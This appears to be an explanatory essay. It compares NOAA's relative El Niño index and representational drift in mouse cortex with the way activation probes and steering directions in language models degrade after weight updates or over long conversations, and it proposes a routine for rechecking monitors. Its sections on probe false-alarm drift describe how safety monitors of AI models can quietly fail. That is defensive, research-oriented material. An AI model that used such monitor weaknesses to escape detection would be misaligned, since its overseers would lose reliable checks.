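N is the Niño 3.4 region's departure from normal, and T is the average departure between 20°S and 20°N. Subtracting T from N reduces the variability, and the scaling factor s restores it so that forecasters can keep the old thresholds. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026) made this index official from 1 February 2026.

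Suppose the tropics are 0.3 °C warmer than normal and s is 1.2.

| Niño 3.4 region | Old index | Relative index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 °C above normal | +0.6, El Niño | (0.6 − 0.3) × 1.2 = +0.36, neutral |
| 0.3 °C below normal | −0.3, neutral | (−0.3 − 0.3) × 1.2 = −0.72, La Niña |

Suppose NOAA adopts a new baseline that is 0.1 °C warmer everywhere. The old index in the top row drops to +0.5, right on the threshold. The relative index stays at +0.36 because N and T both fall by 0.1.

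NOAA's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) lists how the new index changed the record of past events. The 2023–24 El Niño fell from +2.1 to +1.5 °C. Three weak El Niño winters (1958–59, 2014–15 and 2019–20) dropped out of the record, and one (1992–93) was added. Two weak La Niña winters from the 1970s also dropped out, while 2024–25 now counts as a La Niña. The index is a new abstraction map, even though NOAA presents the change as a better measurement of El Niño and not a new definition, so anyone who compares two studies has to check which map each one used.

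#### Is the new index better?

L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024), in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, tested the relative index in three temperature datasets. With it, past events kept their labels more consistently when the baseline changed. It explained about 5–10 percentage points more of the variation in winter rainfall in parts of eastern Australia and the southern United States, though it did not do better everywhere or in every season. The gain is modest, but rainfall is the right thing to test against because it is the effect users of the index care about.

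The new index is harder to forecast in the first half of the year, when correlations between forecasts and observations are up to 0.3 lower. This is partly because El Niño warms the rest of the tropics after a delay, so subtracting T removes some of the event along with the long-term warming. L'Heureux and colleagues say the index would need another review if the trend in the Niño regions diverged strongly from the trend in the tropics as a whole. Few people who propose a macro-variable say in advance what would make it obsolete, but more should do so.

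WMO links the old index's bias to the 2016–17 La Niña. The index barely crossed NOAA's threshold of −0.5 °C and did not reach the −0.8 °C that Australia's weather bureau requires, so the two agencies sent different signals. By June 2017, crop losses, livestock deaths and food shortages from drought had affected 26.5 million people in the Horn of Africa. WMO thinks a clearer signal could have supported earlier action. The Indian Ocean also contributed to the drought, so it is hard to say how much the index mattered.

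#### Ranking the 2026 event

The choice of index also affects the ranking of the current El Niño. Geo News' *Record El Nino?* (2026) compares statements from several weather agencies. Hausfather's *‘Super El Niño’ reaches ‘remarkable’ all-time record* (2026) calculates daily values under both of NOAA's conventions. The three-month value comes from the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026).

| Measure | Result for 2026 |
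|---|---|
| Actual sea temperature, central equatorial Pacific (UK Met Office) | Higher than in any earlier El Niño |
| Departure from normal, Niño 3 region (Japan) | Strongest since 1949 |
| Daily Niño 3.4, old convention, 19 September | 3.07 °C, level with the 2015 record of 3.08 °C |
| Daily Niño 3.4, relative, mid-September | About 2.5 °C, some 0.7 °C below the 1982 record |
| Three-month relative index, August–October | 2.0 °C |

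A three-month relative value of 2.5 °C would be higher than in any event since 1950. In November, the Climate Prediction Center estimated about a 60% chance of reaching that value, whereas WMO already ranks the event first. The event is very strong by all these measures, but its rank is less certain.

### One index value, several El Niños

Subtracting the tropical average doesn't help when two El Niños with the same index value have different effects. The 2015–16 El Niño had about the same value on the old index as those of 1982–83 and 1997–98. But far fewer deep rain clouds formed over the eastern Pacific in 2015–16, and that El Niño affected rain in the western United States less than expected. Chance weather could explain one odd season, but Spuler and colleagues cite several studies of patterns that share an index value and differ in their effects, causes and responses to global warming.

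The warming in the 2026 El Niño is concentrated in the east. In late November, the water was 5.2 °C warmer than normal off South America, 2.4 °C warmer in the Niño 3.4 region and only 0.3 °C warmer in the Niño 4 region further west. A forecast based on the average effect of past El Niños could be wrong for this pattern, even if the Niño 3.4 value is right.

Splitting El Niño into types would address this, but would leave fewer events of each type to learn from. If a record holds 24 El Niños, three types would have an average of eight each, too few to estimate an effect on rainfall with much confidence. Adding a second index, for the difference between east and west, would use all 24 events. It assumes that the effect changes smoothly from one pattern to the next, which seems reasonable with so little data. For a language model, splitting is the easier choice because collecting more data takes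 only computing time.

### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

In neuroscience, the map from fine states to coarse values can change even when the behaviour doesn't. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues of mice that had already learned a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex gradually changed the places in the maze where they were most active, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. A *decoder*, a formula that estimates the mouse's position from neural activity, therefore did worse the more days separated fitting from testing.

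A small example shows what a decoder loses and what remains. On day 1, neuron 1 follows the mouse's position p and neuron 2 follows its speed v. The two quantities are independent and have equal variance. By day 20 the code has rotated by 60 degrees:

neuron 1 = 0.50p − 0.87v, neuron 2 = 0.87p + 0.50v.

The old decoder uses only neuron 1, so its correlation with position has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The two neurons together still contain all the information about position, because 0.50 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2 still equals p.

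To realign the recordings, researchers can look for the rotation R that brings the new activity closest to the old:

minimise the sum of ‖R x_new(i) − x_old(i)‖²,

where i runs over moments with the same position and speed on both days. The old decoder then works again. Earlier studies of single brain regions fit this picture, since *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes their drift as consistent with transformations that preserve the distances between neural states. The same approach can help a brain–computer interface, whose user would otherwise have to train a new decoder whenever the signals change.

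Realignment requires matched moments or some other landmark. If p and v both follow the same bell curve, the cloud of neural states looks identical after any rotation. Researchers could not recover R from the two clouds alone, for the same reason that they could not separate the two sources of warming from temperature data alone.

Some drift needs no correction. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses theories in which activity changes mainly along directions that don't affect the rest of the brain. Some apparent drift also isn't a change in the code. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes part of the apparent drift to changes in arousal, running and other behaviour. It found similar drift in a part of the hippocampus whose neurons had no reliable response to the pictures shown. That region serves as a null model, because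 drift measured there can't come from a change in a code for pictures.

The speed of drift also varies. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, the same neuron could keep a stable response to one kind of stimulus while its response to natural scenes changed. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites a finding that smelling an odour every day halves the rate of drift for that odour. A single schedule of checks would therefore be too frequent for some variables and too rare for others.

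### Probes and directions after an update

An artificial network's weights stay fixed until somebody changes them, so its representations can't drift from day to day as a brain's can. But developers fine-tune models, compress their weights and replace old versions with new ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually evaluate a probe only on the model they built it for.

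The threshold can fail first. Suppose a probe's scores on ordinary prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives false alarms on 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 0.5, for honest and deceptive replies alike, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but the false alarm rate rises to 3.4%.

With a new average m and standard deviation s, the rate for a threshold t is

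1 − Φ((t − m)/s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses a model of this kind to explain how false alarms change after an update. The calculation needs no examples of the bad behaviour, only prompts known to be harmless, so developers have little excuse for skipping it.

It isn't sufficient, though. The same paper describes work by Das and Fioretto, who trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to the version tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy fell at most layers. For the same pair of models, *Operating-Point Failure* found that the false alarm rate stayed within a factor of two, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

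*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes less sensitive to updates. It describes each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of 315 reference prompts, instead of by the activations themselves. After an update, the developer runs the reference prompts again. If the update has only rotated the activations, as in the maze example, the angles stay the same. According to *Operating-Point Failure*, Bakker and Louizos found that multi-layer probes of this type changed less in AUC after updates to Qwen2.5. The method can't help if the update changes which prompts have similar activations.

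Probes can keep working after quite large changes to the system. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to carry one of five hidden concepts. Probes trained under one combination of fine-tuning and prompting could still identify the concept under many others.

#### Reading transfers better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). They fitted a linear map between each pair of models on neutral text, without any labels for the concepts. They then scored a transferred probe by how much of the target model's own performance it kept:

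(AUC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUC of the target's own probe − 0.5).

If the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.90 and the transferred one 0.84, the score is 0.34/0.40, or 85%. The actual scores were between 81% and 91%. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Within each model, the direction that best detected a concept also differed from the one that best changed it.

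Two versions of one model should be more alike than Llama and Gemma, so the results for an ordinary update would probably be better than these figures. Developers should still test both reading and steering on a new version, because of the gap between them.

#### Changes within one conversation

A direction can also fail while the weights stay the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can look non-factual by the end, and vice versa. It also reports that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

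The representation changed mostly for statements about the subject of the conversation and stayed the same for unrelated general facts. A developer who tests a truth probe on facts such as the capital of France would therefore miss the problem, even if the probe had reversed for the claims under discussion. The test statements have to come from the conversation itself. For the same reason, a probe trained on English prompts needs to be tested on translated ones before anyone relies on it in another language.

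### A maintenance routine

The routine below is a proposal for rechecking a variable inside a language model. Its thresholds are starting points that developers should adjust according to the potential harm.

| What to measure again | When | Result that calls for action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts | After any change to the weights or the standing instructions, and monthly on recent prompts | The rate doubles | Reset the threshold |
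| AUC on labelled examples, including long conversations | After any change to the weights, and for each new language or kind of input | A fall of more than 0.05 | Realign or retrain the probe |
| Change in behaviour when researchers set the variable | For each new model version | A difference of more than five percentage points from the old version | Estimate the effects again and regroup the states |
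| Effects of different states with the same value | For each new model version, language or kind of input | A difference of more than five percentage points | Split the variable |
| Prediction of behaviour on new prompts | For each new model version | No better than with shuffled data, even after regrouping | Retire the variable |

With 2,000 prompts, a 1% rate gives about 20 false alarms and a 2% rate gives about 40. Chance typically shifts the first count by about four and the second by about six, so a doubling of the rate would be easy to detect.

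The order of the rows matters because a failed intervention means little if the probe no longer reads the right states. Developers should first repair the probe by realigning it with something simple, such as a rotation or a linear map fitted on neutral text, and then test it on prompts not used in the fitting. The map should be simple because a very flexible one could make almost any variable from the old model seem to fit the new one.

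Splitting a variable is the right response when each part still predicts behaviour, as when harmfulness and refusal turned out to have different effects. Dropping a variable requires stronger evidence than a failure at one layer.

Developers should also keep computing the old variable for a while alongside the new one. The National Weather Service still updates the old El Niño index for people who need continuity. When NOAA switched to a new temperature dataset in August 2026, it published index values from both datasets so that users could tell a change in the data from a change in the ocean. WMO recommends updating the 30-year baseline at least every ten years, and L'Heureux and colleagues would recalculate the scaling factor at the same time. Model developers can make a cleaner comparison than climate agencies can, because they can store the old weights and run both versions on the same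 prompts.
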